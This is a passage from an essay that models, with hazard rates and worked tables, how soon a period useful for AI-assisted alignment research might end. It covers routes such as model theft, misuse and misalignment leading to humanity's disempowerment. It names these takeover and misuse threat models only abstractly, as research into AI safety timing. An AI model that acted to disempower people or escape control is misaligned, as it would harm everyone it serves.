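Some stages can't start until the one before has finished. The thief in the earlier example has to copy the model, then run it without safeguards, then use it to cause a catastrophe. Such a route takes the sum of its stages' times. Other stages can develop side by side. A biological attack might require a sufficiently capable model, automated laboratory equipment and a group determined to carry it out. That route is ready when the last of these is in place, so it takes the maximum of their times. The window closes as soon as any one route is complete, so its closing time is the minimum of the routes' times.

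Suppose three durations are independent and average two years each. Suppose also that they are exponentially distributed, which means that the chance of finishing in the next month is always the same, however long the wait has already been. (These durations are illustrations, as are all the hazards in the later examples.)

| What takes two years each | Rule | Average time to the end | Chance of reaching the end within a year |
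|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages in sequence | Sum | 6 years | 1.4% |
| Three stages in parallel | Maximum | 3.67 years | 6% |
| Three separate routes | Minimum | 0.67 years | 78% |

An item that takes two years on average finishes at a rate of 0.5 a year. With three under way, the combined rate is 1.5 a year, so on average the first finishes after 1/1.5, or 0.67, years. The remaining two have a combined rate of 1 a year, so the next finishes a year later, and the last takes another two years, for a total of 3.67 years. In *Order Statistics*, his university lecture notes, Tsun illustrates the time to the first finish with a passenger who can take any of four buses and wants to know how soon the first will come.

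Two estimators who both write "about two years" for each of three items can therefore disagree by a factor of nine about how long the window will stay open. They disagree even more about the next twelve months, the period people can best plan for.

An average duration only makes sense for something that will eventually happen. A thief may never try to copy the model, and a route that people successfully block is never completed. If a route has a 20% chance of ever being completed, an average duration of six years applies only to the 20% of futures in which it is. The exponential assumption is also doubtful for stages that have a minimum duration. An automated laboratory can't be built in a week, for example, so a very early finish is less likely than the table suggests.

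For a route whose stages happen in sequence, the estimate should change a lot as stages finish. The expected wait is six years when all three stages remain, but only two years when one remains. By OpenAI's definition, the first stage of the cyberattack route finished in September 2026, so an estimator who had expected that route to take six years should now count only the remaining stages.

### Adding hazard rates

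It is often easier to work with hazard rates than with durations. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the window closes, given that it is still open. If the total hazard h stays constant, the chance that the window is still open after t years is:

P(open at t) = e^(−h × t)

The median closing time, by which there is a 50% chance that the window has closed, is ln 2 / h, or about 0.69 / h. The derivation is in Random's *The Exponential Distribution*, part of an online probability textbook.

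Suppose misalignment has a hazard of 10% a year, misuse 15% and structural disruption 5%. The total is 30% a year, which gives a median of 2.3 years until the window closes. An estimator who considers only misuse gets 4.6 years. At the total rate, the chance of the window closing within one year is 26%, slightly less than 30%, because the rate applies only while the window is open.

Each route's chance of closing the window first is its share of the total hazard: 1/3 for misalignment, 1/2 for misuse and 1/6 for structural disruption. Medical statisticians call this competing risks. *Understanding competing risks* (Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues, 2011) describes it as a two-step process. The total hazard determines when something happens, and the relative sizes of the separate hazards at that moment determine what happens.

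The routes' hazards can be added even if the routes share causes, provided that each hazard is the chance per year that its route closes a window that is still open. The probabilities of each route being the first to succeed add up to the total for the same reason. Shared causes affect how the hazards change over time. Suppose the total hazard is 5% a year if alignment is easy and 55% if it is hard, and the two cases are equally likely. The average hazard is 30%, but the median closing time is 3.4 years, compared with 2.3 years for a constant 30% hazard. If the window is still open after two years, the easy case has become more likely, and the estimated hazard should fall from 30% to about 18% a year.

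An estimator who already has a probability for a fixed period can convert it to a constant hazard:

h = −ln(1 − p) / T

If the hazard is constant, a 46% chance of closing within three years means a hazard of about 21% a year and a median of 3.4 years. Over long periods, assuming a constant hazard can be badly misleading. In 2023, superforecasters gave a median estimate of 80% that the systems in Carlsmith's first premise would be feasible by 2070. That is a forecast of capability, so it is only a rough stand-in for the end of the window. With a constant hazard, it implies a median date in the mid-2040s. If the hazard instead starts low and doubles every five years, the median moves to the mid-2060s.

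### When hazards grow

Growth has the opposite effect if the estimator starts from today's hazard instead of a fixed total. If every hazard doubles each year, the window closes sooner and the choice of framing matters less. The chance that the window is still open now depends on the hazard accumulated up to that point, and for an initial hazard h the median is:

median = log₂(1 + 0.48 / h)

For all three routes, with h at 0.30, this gives 1.4 years. For the 15% route alone, it gives 2.1 years.

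| How the hazards change | Median for all three routes | Median for the 15% route alone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.31 years | 4.62 years | 2.31 years |
| Double every year | 1.38 years | 2.07 years | 0.69 years |
| Double every four months | 0.85 years | 1.14 years | 0.29 years |

The gap between the medians shrinks when hazards double regularly, because a hazard that starts at half the size reaches the larger one's starting level after one doubling. Halving the starting hazard can therefore delay the median by at most one doubling time, which makes even a tenfold disagreement about the hazard manageable. Constant hazards of 3% and 30% a year give medians of 23 years and 2.3 years, but if both hazards double yearly from those levels, the medians are 4.1 and 1.4 years.

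We might expect the hazards to grow because AI capabilities are growing quickly. METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. David Demitri Africa, who used METR's data to estimate when AI will automate alignment research, says this length doubles about every 129 days on the recent trend and about every seven months on the long-run trend. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time. If hazards grew in proportion, the bottom row of the table would be about right, and the two framings would differ by less than four months.

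But hazards need not grow in proportion to task length. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That growth was linear, while METR's measure of task length doubled repeatedly over the same period. Both measures cover the same generations of AI systems, so whether capability seems to grow exponentially depends partly on the scale. Nobody knows which scale a hazard would follow, if either. It might instead stay near zero until systems pass some threshold and then jump.

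METR, the AI Security Institute and Epoch measure what AI systems can do, but none of them directly measures the chance per year that the window will close. Allignol and colleagues can estimate hazards from a trial because it had many patients. Of the 636 diabetic dialysis patients who received a placebo, 243 had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiac death as their first event, and 129 died of something else first. To estimate the window's hazards this way, researchers would need to observe it closing hundreds of times.

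There are other reasons to expect some growth. A route with sequential stages becomes more dangerous as the early stages finish, and as each advance spreads to more developers, more people have the chance to make a mistake. But defenders can use AI too, and the pauses of 2026 suggest that serious incidents make companies more careful. An estimator could reasonably assume growth over the next year or two, but a particular doubling time, or five years of continued doubling, is much harder to defend.

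Capability trends are also getting harder to track. Africa's extrapolation reaches tasks of four to five days by April 2027, but METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks did not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Anyone who ties the hazard to this trend may soon be unable to check whether it has continued.

### Calendar time and capability

The window is a range of AI capability as well as a period of time. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* calls this range the "sweet spot", where frontier AI systems can greatly improve people's ability to deal with the alignment problem but cannot disempower humanity, given the measures people have taken to stop them. The concept leaves out misuse and structural disruption, so the window could close while AI is still in the sweet spot.

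How long the world spends in this range depends on how wide the range is, how fast capabilities advance, and whether people can slow that advance. If the range is 12 points wide on some scale and capabilities advance by 12 points a year, the world crosses it in a year. A six-month pause would extend that to 18 months, and so would better countermeasures that widen the range to 18 points. But the countermeasures would also raise the level at which systems become dangerous, which a pause would not. Researchers could then safely use more capable systems, which are probably better at research.

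A pause also tends to delay closure by less than its length, because people can still steal or misuse existing systems. Suppose the total hazard starts at 30% a year and doubles every year, and that every developer stops for the first six months, which holds the hazard at 30%. The median closing time moves from 1.38 to 1.67 years, a delay of three and a half months. The delay would be the full six months only if the hazard were zero during the pause, for example because developers had secured existing models so well that nobody could steal or misuse them.

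Carlsmith thinks that if people can manage only a limited amount of restraint, there is a case for using it inside the sweet spot. An earlier pause would mostly give more time for slow human research, and during a later one researchers would have to work with systems that could disempower everyone. But he also doubts that the amount of restraint is fixed, since early pauses could give companies and governments practice in coordinating and make later pauses easier. He adds that people who race to the brink while promising to stop at the last moment invite scepticism about whether they will. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* similarly argues that the faster AI development is going, the longer it takes to stop.

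A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects to his diagrams, which show one line for how capable AI is and another for how capable it can safely be. The commenter argues that each developer has its own pair of lines, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith accepts that there are many developers but prefers the simpler picture. The objection matters a lot for dating the end of the window, because if the window closes when anyone builds the first dangerous system, a careful developer's pause delays that date only if that developer would have been the first to build one.

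Useful AI research may also continue after the sweet spot ends. Carlsmith calls the next range the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. Researchers could continue there if they had already made enough progress on giving AI systems good motives. The window, as defined, would have closed, but the estimator should not assume that alignment research then stops.

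### How much of the window is usable

A closing date gives the length of the window only if the estimator also knows when the window opens. If the hazards are constant and total 30% a year, and AI becomes useful for some kind of research only a year from now, there is a 26% chance that the window closes before that research can start. If it doesn't, the median time left is still 2.3 years, because a constant hazard doesn't depend on how much time has passed. If the hazards instead double every year from that level, the chance of closing before the research can start is 35%, and the median time left if it doesn't is only 10 months.

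The window will probably open at different times for different kinds of research. Africa tentatively estimates that AI will automate well-defined mathematical and theoretical work 6 to 12 months later than empirical machine learning. If hazards double every year, that delay would use up a large part of the window.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* asks whether AI will first bring a tenfold speedup to safety research or to research that makes AI more capable. Its author rated five areas of each on seven factors, such as how clearly researchers can measure success and how much they depend on new insights. On a scale where 10 means easiest to speed up, the capability areas averaged 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04, mainly because progress is so hard to measure. Tests for dangerous capabilities scored 5.93, higher than improvements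 to pretraining, which depend heavily on computing power.

The author imagines that capability research becomes ten times faster in 2030 but alignment research speeds up only in 2032. In those two years, AI would advance as far as it would in 20 years at today's pace. The window would then be nearly useless for alignment, however long it stayed open before 2030.

The author spent about a week on the model and warns that its results are highly uncertain. They depend on how the factors are weighted and on ratings that come partly from language models. A commenter argues that task length will hinder capability research more than the ratings indicate, because once AI systems can do most week-long tasks, developers will need a long time just to test whether a new system is better. Much alignment research could still proceed through tasks that take minutes or hours. If the commenter is right, the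 gap between the two kinds of research may be smaller than the averages indicate.

Direct statements about the length of the window are rare and vague. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, which uses computing figures from early 2023, is the most explicit. Its author, who worked at Open Philanthropy, expected superintelligence to be "years or months away" once AI could speed up alignment research more than threefold. That range includes nearly every figure in the examples above. It also measures the time until superintelligence, and the window could close well before then.

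A more recent view comes from Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, who thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him. Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but wants them to slow AI development now because there is no compelling evidence that the plans will survive the transition to superhuman systems. If superintelligence arrives that soon, the safe period can last at most two or three years unless somebody solves alignment first. But "could arrive" is a weaker claim than a median forecast, so Irving's statement can't replace one.

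Even a short window could contain a lot of research. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* gives a simple model of a cautious group of developers some months ahead of its competitors. The group keeps its lead until further progress would be too dangerous, then stops and puts all its effort into alignment until the others catch up. The author assumes that an AI system makes as much progress with 100 tokens (short pieces of text) as a human researcher does in a second. The computers that trained the system could then run enough copies to make each month of lead worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months.

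The author admits to more or less making up the figure of 100 tokens, so the result only illustrates the scale. The main limitation is supervision. If people have to check the work, the number of checkers and their reading speed limit the research, and the extra copies add little. Anyone who stole the model would also eliminate the whole lead at once.

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* gives much lower figures, arguing that AI systems which are still safe can make safety research three to five times faster, and perhaps ten times with slightly more capable models. Uncertainty about the speedup can matter as much as the framing. In the example with yearly doubling, a median window of 1.4 years at five times the normal speed gives about seven years' worth of research, while one of 2.1 years at three times the speed gives about six. An estimator who has only guessed the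 speedup would probably gain more from refining that guess than from spending weeks deciding between the two dates.

### What to work on

A conjunctive estimate favours breaking the weakest link, the stage that people can most easily prevent. If they can only delay it, the order of the stages matters. Suppose a route has three stages that take one, two and three years on average. In sequence, they take six years, and delaying any of them by a year delays the route by a year. If they run in parallel, the average is 3.9 years. Delaying the slowest stage by a year then delays the route by about 10 months, but delaying the fastest gains only about five months, because the others will often still be unfinished anyway. (Formulas for sums and maxima with unequal averages like these are in Bibinger (2013), in *Notes on the sum and maximum of independent exponentially distributed random variables*.)

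In a disjunctive estimate, removing one route still leaves others by which the window can close. With constant hazards, removing the 15% misuse route moves the median from 2.3 to 4.6 years, a large gain, but half of the original hazard remains. Removing the 10% misalignment route as well moves the median to 13.9 years. The second step removes a smaller hazard but gains far more time, because the hazard that remains is much lower. Work on a single route can therefore look disappointing on its own but still be worth doing as part of a wider effort.

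If hazards double yearly, removing the misuse route adds only 0.7 years to the median. Stopping the growth while leaving all three routes in place would add slightly more, raising the median from 1.4 to 2.3 years. This favours working on whatever drives all the hazards up, such as very fast progress in capabilities or competition between developers. Removing the misuse route and stopping the growth together would bring the median back to 4.6 years.

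These calculations assume that blocking one route leaves the others unchanged. *Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality* describes the same assumption in medicine, where a survival curve for one risk applies to a hypothetical world without the others. Allignol and colleagues point out that we can't in general learn from data on first events how the times to different events depend on each other. There are reasons to expect some dependence with AI. If strict limits on access stopped misuse but raised the other hazards by 5 percentage points in total, the median would be 3.5 years instead of 4.6.

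Reducing one hazard can also make the others look worse than they are. Suppose better security cuts the misuse hazard from 15% to 5% a year, and better alignment methods cut the misalignment hazard from 10% to 8%. The median closing time rises from 2.3 to 3.9 years, but the probability that misalignment is what closes the window also rises, from 33% to 44%. A planner who looked only at that probability might conclude that the alignment work had failed.

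The two framings also lead to different choices of research project. These are the chances that a project finishes before the window closes:

| Project | Routes counted | Constant hazards | Hazards double yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Misuse only | 86% | 81% |
| One year | All three | 74% | 65% |
| Three years | Misuse only | 64% | 22% |
| Three years | All three | 41% | 5% |

The framing only modestly changes a one-year project's chance of finishing before the safe period ends. For a three-year project with growing hazards, it changes that chance by a factor of more than four, even though the median dates are only eight months apart. Someone choosing long projects therefore has more reason to check for missing routes than someone choosing short ones. Splitting a long project into parts that are useful on their own would reduce the loss if the safe period ends early, whichever estimate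 is right.
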